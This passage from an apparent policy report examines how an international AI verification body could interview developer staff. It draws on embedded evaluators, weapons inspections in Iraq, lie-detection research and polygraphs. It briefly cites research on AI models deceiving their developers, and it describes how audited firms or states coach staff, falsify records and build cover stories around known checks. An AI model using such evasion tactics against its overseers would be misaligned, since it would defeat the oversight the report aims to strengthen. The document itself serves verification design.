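Scher proposes that the verification body keep full-time auditors inside selected AI developers. The proposal is modelled on the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which has stationed inspectors permanently at every American nuclear power plant since 1978 to watch daily operations and check compliance. An engineer with a concern could talk to an auditor without waiting for the next round of visits. The auditors would also learn what is normal at the company and might notice changes, such as a team no longer coming to the canteen or a new lock on a corridor.

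One disadvantage of resident inspectors is that the developer controls the building, and its cameras would show who went to the inspectors' office and for how long. Resident inspectors would therefore suit questions and reports of minor mistakes better than reports of a secret state project, though they could still remind people of the next visit to the secure building. They would also cost more than the visits. Two inspectors each working 1,700 hours a year would spend about ten times as long at the developer as the 333 hours in the table, although they would do much other work besides receiving reports.

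Inspectors who spend years with the same people may come to like them and stop asking awkward questions. The body could rotate inspectors every few years and occasionally send a separate team to examine the same site. If that team found problems that the resident inspectors had not mentioned, the inspectors might have become too close to the staff. If only managers approached the inspector, the rest of the staff were probably afraid to. Resident inspectors also cannot help at sites that the state has not declared.

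### Can staff confide in embedded evaluators?

AI developers have begun to admit outsiders in a similar role. In September 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, pledged to bring independent evaluators into the company, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. These "embedded evaluators" work under voluntary contracts rather than a treaty, and they mainly examine AI models and safety practices. Their terms show how much private contact with staff the two developers have been willing to allow.

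More than 100 researchers and others soon said in an open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), that evaluators should have no other significant business with the developer, keep full editorial control, and disclose what access they had. A channel for staff concerns needs the same independence, because an evaluator that hopes for more work from the company has a reason to withhold bad news.

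Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic said its evaluators would have access comparable to an employee's and could speak with staff. Its first evaluator is Faculty, part of the consultancy Accenture. Anthropic pays Accenture for the work, and the two companies already run a joint business group, which is hard to reconcile with the letter's condition on other business. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that the details of Faculty's access and reporting were still unsettled in October. The evaluators' right to speak with staff is promising, but employees may still be unable to raise a concern without Anthropic finding out.

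OpenAI's terms are clearer. In November it announced agreements with four organisations, including Apollo Research, which tests whether AI models deceive their developers. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says it is sending six people to OpenAI for four months with "scoped rules of access". The team can suggest employees to interview but may speak only to those OpenAI has authorised, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. If any other employee approaches the team, it must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026, a report by the American broadcaster NPR).

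An unauthorised OpenAI employee therefore cannot confide in Apollo without the company's involvement. Even authorised employees have limited protection, because OpenAI knows who they are and there may be few of them. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. She also objected that none of the four could read the company's internal Slack messages.

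*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the newsletter writer thezvi, quotes Apollo's explanation that it also cannot publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. Thezvi adds that none of the four assessments examines whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments, the subject a whistleblower would most likely want to raise.

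Boise State Public Radio also reports OpenAI's response that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that the company expects to deepen these relationships. OpenAI says assessors can ask to speak to other employees and can ask the company for statements about things they have learned informally. Developers also have reason to be cautious, because evaluators might take trade secrets to a rival. Reuters reports that one measure under discussion was to have company employees observe the evaluators at work. That might protect the secrets, but few employees would report their employer in front of a colleague assigned to watch.

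Events at OpenAI may have made staff even more reluctant. In October the company dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them believe the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. One of them, Mikita Balesni, said former colleagues feared that the company would search their personal phones for messages. OpenAI disputes this account. Whoever is right, employees who have heard it will think carefully before approaching an evaluator. Staff on a secret state project would probably have more to fear than these employees, who work for a private company in a democracy.

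A verification body that wanted to use embedded evaluators as a contact point would have to change these terms. Any employee would need the right to speak privately to an evaluator about subjects the parties agreed in advance, and the evaluator would need the right to report the conversation to the body without asking the company. Apollo can already explain publicly how its limited access affects its conclusions. An agreement could extend that right to cover contact with staff. Evaluators would then regularly publish how many employees they had asked to meet, how many requests the company had refused and how often it had insisted on being present.

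## Obtaining the right to interview staff: the record of weapons inspections

OpenAI decides which of its employees an outside evaluator may question. A verification body would need to choose interviewees itself, so the agreement must give it the legal right to do so. Weapons inspectors and labour inspectors already have such rights, but only some of them can question an employee without a minder, a representative of the state or employer who sits in on the interview. The hardest test of an interview right came in Iraq between November 2002 and March 2003, when inspectors could ask to question anyone in private, but most of the people they asked refused.

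### Four legal models

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, inspectors may interview anyone who works at the facility they are inspecting, but only with representatives of the inspected state in the room. The state may object to a question as irrelevant. If the head of the inspection team insists, the question goes to the state in writing, and the state answers instead of the employee. The team can mention a refusal in its report, and the head of the inspecting organisation must then take the matter up with the state if it cooperated poorly. Acts Online's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, a copy of the Convention's inspection rules, also includes a right to interview victims, eyewitnesses and medical staff after an alleged chemical attack.

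Scher cites the Convention as a precedent for interviewing AI researchers, and suggests that a researcher's own country might oversee the interview to guard against misconduct. In the invented case, an official of the state that ordered the secret run would then be in the room with the engineer. The Convention's rule works for facts the state is happy to disclose, such as how a chemical plant operates, but it is a poor model for uncovering something the state wants to hide.

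The strongest right to interview staff comes from *United Nations Security Council Resolution 1441* of November 2002. It gave two groups of inspectors private access to any official or other person in Iraq. The UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC) dealt with chemical and biological weapons and missiles, and the IAEA with nuclear weapons. The inspectors could choose the place and manner of each interview, exclude Iraqi observers, and help interviewees and their families travel abroad for interviews.

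The IAEA's standard safeguards agreement and the model Additional Protocol allow inspectors to examine records, take samples and apply seals, among other things, but neither lists interviews. Inspectors often talk to staff during visits, but the wide interview authority that Baker describes depends in practice on the state's cooperation. When the IAEA's director general sought access to individuals in Iran in 2005, he said this went beyond the formal requirements of both agreements.

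Labour inspectors have a clearer right to interview staff. The International Labour Organization's 1947 Convention 81 lets them enter a workplace without notice and question the employer or staff "alone or in the presence of witnesses". They must also keep the source of any complaint confidential. But these inspectors work for the state whose companies they visit, so the Convention protects staff from their employer but not from their government.

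| | Chemical Weapons Convention | Resolution 1441 | IAEA agreements | ILO Convention 81 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who | Staff of the inspected facility | Any official or other person | No express right | Employer and staff |
| Place | The facility | Anywhere, including abroad | Not covered | The workplace |
| Minders | Present | Only if inspectors agree | Not covered | Inspector may exclude them |
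| Family travel | Not covered | Inspectors may arrange it | Not covered | Not covered |
| Refusal | Inspectors may report it | A failure to cooperate is a "material breach" | Not covered | National penalties for obstruction |

None of the four texts mentions tape recorders, which became one of the main obstacles in Iraq.

### Minders and tape recorders in Iraq

Inspectors first needed to know whom to interview. According to UNMOVIC's *Twelfth quarterly report of the Executive Chairman* (2003), the commission asked Iraq in December 2002 for the names of everyone who had worked on its banned weapons. Iraq's reply left out even some people whom Iraq had named in an earlier declaration. The IAEA received a better list, which named 430 key technical staff from the former nuclear programme and covered most of the essential people.

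UNMOVIC then asked people to come to private interviews in Baghdad, often the next day. At first nobody agreed to be questioned alone. On 25 January two people refused to talk without a witness, according to a joint press statement from the IAEA (2003). An IAEA team flew by helicopter to interview a third person at a former nuclear site. He also declined to speak alone, so the team questioned him with an Iraqi official present.

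Iraq had promised on 20 January to "encourage" people to accept. The first three changed their minds just before the next round of talks on 8 February, more than ten weeks after inspections began. A similar delay would take up more than half of a four-month training run.

The table shows the count at four points in 2003. The January figures come from a correction by the IAEA (2003), and the 7 March figures come from *Oral introduction of the 12th quarterly report of UNMOVIC* by Hans Blix (2003), who headed the commission. The final figures are from Arms Control Today's *Inspectors' Accomplishments in Iraq, 2002-2003* (2003).

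| UNMOVIC's count up to | Private interviews sought | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 28 January | 16 requests to 13 people | None held |
| 28 February | 28 people | All refused at first; 3 then agreed |
| 7 March | 38 people | 10 agreed, 7 of them in the last week |
| Withdrawal on 18 March | 54 interviews | 14 held |

The Congressional Research Service's *Iraq* says Iraq reportedly discouraged scientists from talking to inspectors in private but had accepted the inspectors' right to private interviews by mid-February 2003. The right was still limited in practice. Many people who no longer asked for a minder asked for a tape recorder instead, and the government could listen to the tape afterwards. In March the IAEA reported that nine of UNMOVIC's private interviews had taken place since 28 February and five had fallen through over conditions set by the interviewee. Others failed over the location.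 In February a biologist came to his appointment but would not accept the place or form of the interview, according to UN News' *As UN inspections continue, proposed interviews with 2 more Iraqis fall through* (2003).

UNMOVIC called off an interview when the person insisted on recording it, whereas the IAEA usually went ahead. The IAEA's *Fifteenth Consolidated Report of the Director General* (2003) says its inspectors interviewed 17 people, choosing both the people and the places. The interviewees first demanded an Iraqi observer and later a recording, and only two eventually spoke alone and without being recorded.

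The IAEA nevertheless found most of its interviews a significant help in understanding Iraq's nuclear capabilities. Its flexibility about recording suited the situation because Iraq had no active nuclear programme and wanted the inspectors to believe this. Engineers could explain on tape what had become of their old projects without contradicting their government. An engineer who knew of a secret programme would have been very unlikely to reveal it on tape. A verification body could therefore accept recorded interviews when it wants technical explanations, but should not treat them as a way to find violations.

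The private interviews were long. UN News' *UN officials conduct 3 more private interviews as inspections press forward* describes one with a senior scientist that lasted about four hours and two others that lasted about two and a half hours each. A verification body would need far more time for interviews like these than for the 20-minute visits to its reporting office.

### Why nobody went abroad

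Blix thought that interviews inside Iraq were hard to shield from outside influence, even without a minder or a tape recorder, and that interviews abroad might solve the problem. Yet neither UNMOVIC nor the IAEA used its right to take people out of the country. UNMOVIC was still examining the practical arrangements at the end of February, and on 7 March Blix said he intended to request such interviews shortly. By then the IAEA had worked out where to hold them, how to choose people and how to guarantee asylum. The inspectors withdrew four months after the Security Council adopted the resolution, before anyone had travelled. The IAEA's only interviews outside Iraq were with three exiles.

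The withdrawal also meant that UNMOVIC lost access to some of its most useful witnesses. Iraq claimed to have destroyed its anthrax in 1991 but had few documents to prove it. According to Arms Control Today, Iraq eventually named scientists who had taken part in the destruction, but the inspectors left before they could interview them. Iraq might have avoided some suspicion by naming them earlier.

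### Were the answers true?

Iraq turned out to be telling the truth in 2003 on the most important question, whether it still had banned weapons. Blix (2003), in *Notes for the briefing of the Security Council*, reported that his inspectors had found no evidence that Iraq had continued or resumed its banned weapons programmes. After the invasion, a much larger American-led search found no stockpiles and concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991. These findings don't confirm every answer individual scientists gave, especially about the past.

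In the early 1990s the answers had been much less reliable. UNMOVIC's predecessor, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), reported to the United Nations that Iraq had "very substantially misled" the commission for four years, until Hussein Kamel defected. UNSCOM had based its favourable conclusions mainly on Iraq's declarations.

Refusals to be interviewed alone are hard to interpret. Iraq had no hidden arsenal in early 2003, yet all of the first 28 people UNMOVIC asked for a private interview refused. Their refusals could easily have been mistaken for proof of hidden weapons. People who live under a violent government have good reason to avoid a private meeting with foreign inspectors, whether or not they know a secret. A refusal can justify a closer look at someone's work, but it is weak evidence of a violation.

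### Iran and South Africa

Iran let the IAEA question some of its scientists but refused for years to let it meet Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, whom the agency wanted to ask about suspected weapons research. The Security Council put him on a sanctions list in 2007 and noted the refusal in his entry, but Iran still refused. Assassins killed him in 2020, apparently before the IAEA ever spoke to him.

Iranian officials have accused the IAEA of helping foreign agents identify the country's nuclear scientists. The accusation is unproven, but several of these scientists have died in attacks, and another man on the 2007 list survived a bomb in 2010. A request for an interview reveals that the person matters. A verification body should therefore not disclose the names of people it asks to interview to the public or to other parties to the agreement.

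After giving up its nuclear weapons, South Africa opened its records and former weapons sites to the IAEA and let inspectors talk to people from the programme. *Report by Hans Blix* credits South Africa with winning the world's confidence through two years of wholehearted cooperation. UNMOVIC's *Observations and Lessons Learned* notes that South Africa and Libya admitted their past programmes and invited inspectors to verify that they had ended, and that other countries accepted their declarations.

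South African engineers could tell the truth without contradicting their government, which had already admitted the main facts. Their case therefore offers little guidance on questioning people whose government is lying. But it shows why an honest state might accept interviews, because staff who confirm its declaration privately and in their own words can help clear it of suspicion.

### Why states resist interviews

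A state may suspect that the inspectors are spies. Governments lent and paid almost all of UNSCOM's staff, and Iraq complained that the commission was collecting intelligence for a few of its members, possibly for use in attacks. Iraq barred American inspectors for a time. In 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the inspections to eavesdrop on Iraqi military communications. UNMOVIC, which replaced UNSCOM, acknowledged a strong perception that UNSCOM had been under American influence.

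When the Security Council replaced UNSCOM with UNMOVIC in 1999, it made the new commission more independent by having it employ its own inspectors on UN contracts. This addressed Iraq's objection but did not help the scientists, who still feared their own government and refused to be interviewed alone.

Iraq also complained that inspectors would always want more, whatever it did, and that their real purpose was to prolong economic sanctions. The Iraq Survey Group, which carried out the American-led search after the invasion, found that Iraq equated the presence of inspectors with continued sanctions. UNMOVIC concedes that proving the absence of weapons may be impossible. An AI developer could face the same problem if each interview led to requests for more. The verification body should have to put each suspicion in writing and, by a fixed date, either close it or call for an inspection.

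Interviews about AI would add a commercial risk. Companies in each of the two rival states would like to hire the other state's best engineers, and an interview abroad would give a company or an intelligence service a chance to recruit one and learn what that engineer knows. The body could reduce this risk by holding such interviews in a third country, keeping other visitors away, and barring its own staff from working for an AI developer for several years afterwards.

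### Existing AI laws

The two main laws in force for developers of advanced models do not expressly give regulators a right to interview staff. The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, lets the European Commission test general-purpose models and demand documents and information from their developers, but its provisions on those powers do not mention interviews. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and it protects some whistleblowers. The state's attorney general can compel testimony under general investigative powers, but these are for investigating suspected breaches rather than for routine checks.

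EU competition law is a better starting point. When Commission officials inspect a company, they can ask any staff member to explain facts or documents and can record the answers. They can also interview anyone who consents. An AI agreement could oblige each party to pass a similar law for its own developers, with private interviews as the norm. The law would also have to override confidentiality agreements and, as Szilard's German example suggests, state secrecy laws.

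### Clauses for an AI agreement

Few governments would voluntarily accept the terms of Resolution 1441, which the Security Council imposed on Iraq, a country that had lost a war. UNMOVIC doubts that future inspectors will receive such broad powers. The clauses below therefore combine private interviews with limits that protect the inspected state.

| Subject | Suggested clause |
|---|---|
| Who | The body may call current and former staff, contractors and responsible officials. The state may not send substitutes. |
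| Notice | None at an inspected site, and no more than 24 hours elsewhere. |
| Place | The body chooses between the site, its own secure building and a third country that has already agreed to act as host. |
| Minders | No representative of the state or employer attends, even at the interviewee's request. A neutral observer may attend. |
| Recording | Neither the state nor the interviewee records the interview. The body keeps notes under a code number and shows them to no government. |
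| Questions | They must concern compliance. A joint panel hears complaints after the interview. |
| Family travel | The state lets the interviewee travel with close family and issues any documents within seven days. |
| Refusal | The state must produce the person or explain their absence within 48 hours. Repeated failures trigger further inspections automatically. |

The right to interview staff needs to include former staff, because people change jobs. The IAEA found that fewer than a third of the group that had developed Iraq's uranium centrifuges still worked for the group's successor company. In the invented case, the developer could transfer the 20 engineers to a new company a week before the interviews, and a right to question only current employees would not cover any of them.

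The ban on minders should have no exceptions. Resolution 1441 let inspectors decide whether to allow minders, so Iraqi scientists could ask for one, and anyone who didn't might have seemed to want to say something in secret. If the agreement forbids minders and recordings for everyone, an engineer who speaks to inspectors alone is only following the rules. The neutral observer, perhaps a lawyer from a third country, would address Scher's concern about misconduct without letting the state listen.

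The verification body also needs the right to take interviewees' families abroad, since a government can punish relatives who stay behind. The parties should settle the host country, visas and housing before the agreement takes effect, because the inspectors in Iraq ran out of time while still arranging them. The body should use this right sparingly and call several people from the same project at once, as with recalled visitors.

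The consequences of refusing an interview need the most careful drafting. In Resolution 1441, the UN Security Council declared that any failure by Iraq to cooperate fully would be a further "material breach", which carried a threat of war. That threat is far too severe a response to a state's failure to produce one engineer for interview, so governments would be reluctant to make it. They might also disagree about whether to act, and UNMOVIC recalls that Iraq exploited divisions in the Security Council.

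Smaller, automatic consequences would be more credible. If the state fails to produce someone for an interview, the body should gain immediate access to the records of that person's work and of the chips they used. If many of a developer's staff refuse to talk, the body could suspend approval of its new training runs until enough agree. This might delay an honest developer, but it could encourage its staff to attend. In Iraq, more people agreed to interviews after the government encouraged them to.

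If the body accepted refusals, it would be less likely to interview someone who knows about the secret run. Suppose it asks to interview 54 of the 500 declared staff in the invented case, chosen at random. If all 54 come, there is a 90 per cent chance that they include at least one of the 20 engineers on the secret run. If only 14 come, as in Iraq, and those who refuse are no more likely than the others to know about the run, the chance falls to 44 per cent. The actual chance would probably be lower, because the 20 engineers have the most reason to refuse.

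## Conducting the interviews

Even when the verification body has the right to interview staff, people who know about a secret training run can lie, and they will have had time to prepare. The body's best chance of catching a lie is to ask about ordinary events that also left evidence elsewhere, so that a false answer contradicts a log, an invoice or a colleague's account. In the invented case, one round might consist of 50 interviews with the developer's 500 technical staff, held in the secured building that they already visit.

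### Preparing a round

The body starts with the declaration's entries for individual employees. The entries for the 20 engineers are either blank or false. The body also collects power readings, fault logs, door records and suppliers' delivery papers. It draws about ten facts from these sources to ask each person about.

The body then chooses whom to call. Some should be people whose entries look odd because the entries are vague, have changed recently or describe work that makes little sense for the company. Baker and colleagues give the example of a large AI company that claims to use $1 billion worth of computing on weather simulations. The body should choose the rest at random, because a state that works out a selection rule can make sure the 20 are not selected.

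Two officials should conduct each interview, one to ask questions and one to take notes. If each interview lasts 90 minutes and five pairs of officials hold three a day, the round of interviews takes four days. People who have finished will tell their colleagues what was discussed, so the body should question members of the same team at the same time, in separate rooms.

### Questions the body can check

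Each question in the table concerns something the developer has declared. The details are invented.

| Interviewee | Declared fact | Question | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI engineer | Worked on Project B in Hall 2 from March to June | What was the longest interruption in April, and what did you do until it was over? | Fault log; teammates' answers |
| AI engineer | Project B had 12 engineers | Who reviewed your last three pieces of code? | Names and dates in the review records |
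| Data-centre technician | Hall 3 stood idle in May | What did you repair in Hall 3 in May? | Spare-parts records; power readings |
| Data-centre technician | Only Project B used Hall 2 | Who called you when something broke at night? | On-call records |
| Procurement officer | All 8,000 chips bought this year went to two declared sites | What was your largest order, and where did the supplier deliver it? | Delivery papers; serial numbers at the sites |
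| Procurement officer | The company is building no new sites | Which orders for cooling equipment did you place or change? | Suppliers' invoices |

An engineer with a false entry for Project B has to describe an interruption they did not experience. Interruptions are common in large training runs. Meta recorded 419 unexpected ones in 54 days of training Llama 3, almost eight a day. The technician's first question works because busy chips need more repairs than idle ones.

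### Comparing answers and following up

After the round, the officials check the interviewees' answers against the records and against each other. Most discrepancies will be honest mistakes. If 50 people each answer ten questions and get 4 per cent of the answers wrong from memory, the officials will find about 20 wrong answers even if the developer has nothing to hide. They should pay more attention to wrong answers that cluster. If four engineers who supposedly worked together all fail to mention a breakdown that stopped their project for two days, it is unlikely that they all forgot it.

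If an interview answer raises suspicion, the body should first look for an innocent explanation in the records it already has. If it finds none, it can recall the person and several colleagues and ask them all for a fuller account of the same weeks. It can also ask the developer for a record that would settle the matter, such as the allocation of chips in one hall for one week. It should request the same record for several other weeks too, so that the developer cannot tell whose answer prompted the request.

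### How many people to interview

Suppose the body draws 50 of the 500 names at random. The chance that it misses all 20 engineers is 450/500 × 449/499 × … × 431/481, or about 12 per cent. It has an 88 per cent chance of interviewing at least one of them, and on average it will interview two. But most of the engineers will probably lie successfully. If each interview with one of the 20 has a 10 per cent chance of exposing the run, the whole round has only about an 18 per cent chance of exposing it.

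More generally, suppose the body interviews a fraction *f* of the staff at random, *k* of the staff know about the violation, and each interview with one of them exposes it with probability *e*. The chance of exposing the violation is then approximately:

1 − (1 − *fe*)<sup>*k*</sup>

The body can improve on 18 per cent by interviewing more people or by choosing them better. Suppose it can pick out 100 staff with odd entries, including 16 of the 20 engineers.

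| Whom the body interviews | Chance of meeting at least one of the 20 | Chance of exposing the run |
|---|---|---|
| 50 at random | 88% | 18% |
| 200 at random, in four rounds without repeats | Over 99% | 56% |
| All 500 | 100% | 88% |
| 50 of the 100 with odd entries | Over 99% | 56% |
| 30 of those 100, and 20 of the other 400 | Over 99% | 40% |

One well-targeted round of interviews does as well as four random ones. It is also quicker, since four quarterly rounds span nine months and the training run may take only four months. The mixed selection in the last row gives up some of this advantage, but it means the state can't put its engineers anywhere they are sure to avoid an interview.

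Better questions help too. If they raise *e* from 10 to 30 per cent, a random round of 50 has a 46 per cent chance of exposing the run. Nobody has measured *e* for interviews of this kind, and research on lying gives only a rough idea of what might raise it.

### Can interviewers tell who is lying?

Interviewers' impressions are a poor guide to whether someone is lying. *Accuracy of deception judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined results from 206 documents and 24,483 people who had tried to tell lies from truths without training or special aids. They were right 54 per cent of the time on average, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. They recognised 61 per cent of truths but only 47 per cent of lies. If two people in a random round of 50 interviews were hiding a violation, interviewers with that accuracy would suspect about 19 of the 48 who knew nothing and one of the two who were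 lying.

Experience doesn't seem to make people better at detecting lies. Police officers, judges and psychologists are no better at it than students, and confident people are no more accurate than hesitant ones.

Nearly three quarters of the 158 possible signs of lying in one large review had no connection with it, and most of the others had only a weak one, according to *I Told You So! Verbal cue beliefs are associated with truth detection*. People around the world still expect liars to look away, fidget and seem nervous. According to the same paper, what people say is more promising than such behaviour, because liars tend to give fewer details and contradict themselves more often.

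*The Science of Lie Detection by Verbal Cues* is more pessimistic. It puts the maximum accuracy from combining such signs at 70 per cent. It also cites simulations in which a slight preference for publishing positive results could explain the existing evidence, even if nobody could detect a lie from words or behaviour. Levine (2022), in *Content, context, cues, and demeanor in deception detection*, also doubts the value of these signs.

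Telling interviewers what to look for can make them worse at spotting liars. In *Arabic within culture forensic interviews*, 43 per cent of untrained observers recognised a liar when they had no instructions, but only 23 per cent did when the researchers told them to look for detail. The study apparently used a single liar, who may have been unusually convincing, but an engineer with a rehearsed story could be just as convincing. Interview notes should therefore record what the person claimed and leave out how nervous they seemed.

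### Holding back evidence and asking the unexpected

Psychologists have had more success with techniques that make lies easier to check. One is the strategic use of evidence, in which interviewers hold back what they know until the person has committed to an account. Suppose the power meter shows that Hall 3 was busy in May, although the developer declared it idle for that month. If the interviewer begins with the reading, a technician covering for the secret run can explain it by inventing a test of the cooling system. If the interviewer first asks which halls were in use that month, an honest technician will probably mention Hall 3, while one who is hiding something may leave it out and then have to explain the reading.

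In 2006, the psychologist Maria Hartwig and colleagues tested this method on Swedish police trainees, who questioned students about a staged theft. Trainees who had learned the method judged 85 per cent of suspects correctly, compared with 56 per cent for the others.

The body may find this result hard to repeat, because the technique works best when suspects don't know what evidence the interviewer has. A state that has negotiated an AI agreement knows which meters and logs the body can read, and can prepare a cover story that fits them. The body would need evidence the state doesn't expect, such as a foreign supplier's records or something a colleague said an hour earlier.

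Interviewers can also ask questions that liars have not prepared for. Aldert Vrij and colleagues (2009) questioned pairs of people who had eaten lunch together and pairs who only claimed to have done so. The liars had agreed on a story about the meal but did not expect to be asked to draw the restaurant. By comparing the drawings, the researchers could classify about 80 per cent of the pairs correctly. An interviewer could similarly ask two engineers who say they shared an office to sketch who sat where.

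In both experiments, people had little to lose and little time to rehearse. Accuracy would probably be lower against engineers whose government had prepared them for weeks.

### Coached answers

Factories that supply Western retailers have long coached staff to pass audits of working conditions. In 2006 *BusinessWeek* reported on Ningbo Beifa, a Chinese pen maker that had failed three audits for Walmart. The company hired a consultant, who explained how to create convincing false records and suggested keeping workers with grievances away on audit day. A Beifa manager told the magazine that the company then passed.

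An AI developer could also falsify its records and coach its staff to match them. This would be harder to do with records kept by a foreign supplier, or with former employees who no longer depend on the company, so the body should include both in every round. It should also insist on interviewing anyone who is away that day as soon as they return.

A verification body should train its interviewers well, pay them itself and send different people to each round. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016), a study of nearly 17,000 factory audits, found that auditors reported fewer violations if they had audited the factory before, if they had less training, or if the supplier paid for the audit.

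One sign of coaching is that people answer the obvious questions fluently but cannot answer other simple questions on the same subject. But lawyers at honest companies also prepare staff for inspections. If interviewers suspect coaching, they should change the questions before they accuse anyone.

Coaching, like vetting for loyalty, can affect all staff at once, which limits how much extra interviews can help. If there is a 50 per cent chance that the state has coached its engineers so well that none of them gives anything away, the chance that a targeted round exposes the run falls from 56 to 28 per cent. Even interviewing all 500 staff would raise it only to 44 per cent.

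### Polygraphs

Some governments might want to add a polygraph, which records heart rate and other bodily responses while a person answers questions. Scher notes that all CIA and NSA staff must take polygraph tests.

The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) drew on 57 studies and found that polygraph tests can detect lies about a specific incident, such as a theft, at rates well above chance but well below perfection, if the person has not learned how to beat the test. In laboratory experiments, the median accuracy score was 0.86, where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means no errors. The Council expected lower accuracy in real use, and called the evidence as a whole "scanty and scientifically weak".

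Screening a whole workforce is harder, because nearly everyone is innocent. The Council imagined testing 10,000 government employees, 10 of them spies. It gave the test a score of 0.90, which is better than it expected of any real polygraph. Examiners can set such a test to catch most spies or to accuse few innocent people, but not both.

| Setting | Spies who fail the test | Innocent people who fail the test |
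|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 8 of 10 | 1,598 of 9,990 |
| Strict | 2 of 10 | 39 of 9,990 |

At the sensitive setting, about 199 of every 200 people who fail are innocent. The Council calculated that if half of the 10,000 were guilty, as might be true of criminal suspects, at least 83 per cent of those who failed the same test would be guilty. The chance that someone who fails is guilty depends far more on the share of guilty people in the group than on the accuracy of the test.

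A verification body does not know which developer is cheating. If it tested the staff of 20 developers with 500 people each, the 20 engineers in the invented case would be among 10,000 people tested. In the Council's example with these proportions, the sensitive setting catches 16 of the 20 and wrongly implicates about 1,600 others.

The strict setting would catch about 4 of the 20 and wrongly implicate 39 people. These results might not identify the cheating developer, even though the body is trying to find a project rather than every person on it. The cheating developer would have about six failures on average, compared with about two for each honest developer, but there would be roughly a one in four chance that at least one of the 19 honest developers also had six or more. The calculation also assumes an unrealistically good test and people who have not practised beating it.

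The Council warned that people can deliberately alter every response the machine measures, and that those with the most to hide have the strongest reason to learn how. Truthful people who think the examiner believes they are guilty may also react like liars. An engineer from a police state could easily feel that way in front of foreign officials.

The Council concluded that polygraphs were not accurate enough to rely on for screening staff at the US Department of Energy, which runs the American nuclear weapons laboratories. It accepted that belief in polygraphs might deter some violations and prompt some confessions, but thought that overconfidence in them could lead officials to relax other checks. Congress told the department to revise its polygraph programme in light of these findings. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy* (2009),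 the options still included both expanding polygraph screening and ending it.

### The case against better lie detectors

Scher proposes funding research into lie detection and using the results on researchers and on officials who would probably know about a secret project. Scher thinks even an unreliable signal could justify further investigation. With a reliable detector, the body could ask a minister one question and skip most of the sampling. Baker and colleagues agree that lie detection could make interviews more robust, but they do not recommend developing it because governments could abuse it.

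A reliable lie detector would probably help the inspected state more than the inspecting body. A government could use it against dissidents and journalists, and also against the verification scheme. The body sees each engineer for a few hours a year, but the state can question them on any day. After every private visit, the state could ask each engineer whether they had reported anything, which would defeat the precautions at the secured building. It could also test recruits for a secret project and keep only the loyal ones.

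The main counterargument is that governments may develop the technology anyway, leaving only the body without it. But this is a better reason to ban the use of lie detectors on AI staff than to fund the research. A ban would be hard to enforce, though engineers could at least report a breach at their next visit, unless the state had already frightened them into silence.

### Protecting trade secrets

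Baker and colleagues suggest limiting interviews, like the visits, to a narrow scope that both sides have agreed on. A published list of questions may suit a 20-minute visit, but in interviews it would help the state coach the interviewees. The parties could instead agree on subjects. Interviewers could ask about dates, places, colleagues, deliveries and numbers of chips, but not about how a model works, what data it was trained on or who the customers are. All the questions in the table above stay within these limits.

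Baker and colleagues recommend a similar balance for verification methods in general, with some details public and others confidential, so that a violator has to worry about checks it cannot foresee. In interviews, the topics would be public but the questions secret. A neutral observer could stop any question that strayed outside the topics. Some permitted answers would still be sensitive, since a rival could infer a project's importance from the number of chips it uses. For such answers, interviewers could ask for a range and request the exact figure only if the range does not fit the declaration.

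In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues doubt that such limits would satisfy a state when its security is at stake. They note that even fairly strict questions can bring out information nobody asked for, and they expect states would never agree to a strong interview scheme in these circumstances. They also warn that inspectors at sensitive sites may notice secrets they were not looking for. Holding interviews away from the workplace avoids this second risk.

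### Signed statements

Scher's model for the proposed regular signed statements from five or more employees is the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. This US law requires chief executives and finance directors to personally certify their company's financial reports and sets criminal penalties for false certification.

If the developer in the invented case chose the five signatories, it could pick people who know nothing about the secret run and would sign in good faith. Even if the verification body chose them at random from the 500 staff, the chance of including any of the 20 engineers would be less than one in five. It would be better for all 500 to sign a statement that they have spent no time on undeclared training runs and know of nobody who has. The 20 would then have to lie in writing to keep the run secret, and some who would have kept quiet might hesitate to lie. Interviewers could also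 refer to the statement in their questions.

The threat of punishment works under Sarbanes-Oxley because the American government wants to catch executives who deceive investors. A state that ordered a prohibited training run would not prosecute engineers for hiding it. Signed statements are therefore more useful when a company is deceiving its own government than when the government is involved in the violation.

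Penalties could also discourage later reports. An engineer who signed a false statement in January would have to admit to a crime to report the run in July. The agreement should therefore let people correct a statement privately, without punishment, for as long as the correction could still help inspectors. Staff should sign or decline at the secured building, because anyone who refused in front of a manager would give themselves away.

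### When the state controls its own staff

Harack and colleagues are sceptical of any method that relies on access to staff. They argue that an interview works only if the interviewees know something and want to reveal it, and that a state can usually prevent this. It can keep witnesses out of reach, threaten their families or give the work only to loyal people.

An agreement could try to regulate how developers recruit staff, where those staff travel and which devices they use. But Harack and colleagues note that a state could follow all these rules and secretly add loyalty tests and threats of its own, and a state that had not done so would find this very hard to prove. They also consider using AI systems to monitor key staff continuously. The state would still have to show that nobody else could be doing the forbidden work, and the monitoring records would be an extremely valuable target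 for spies. They think accounting for all advanced AI hardware instead would be comparatively easy.

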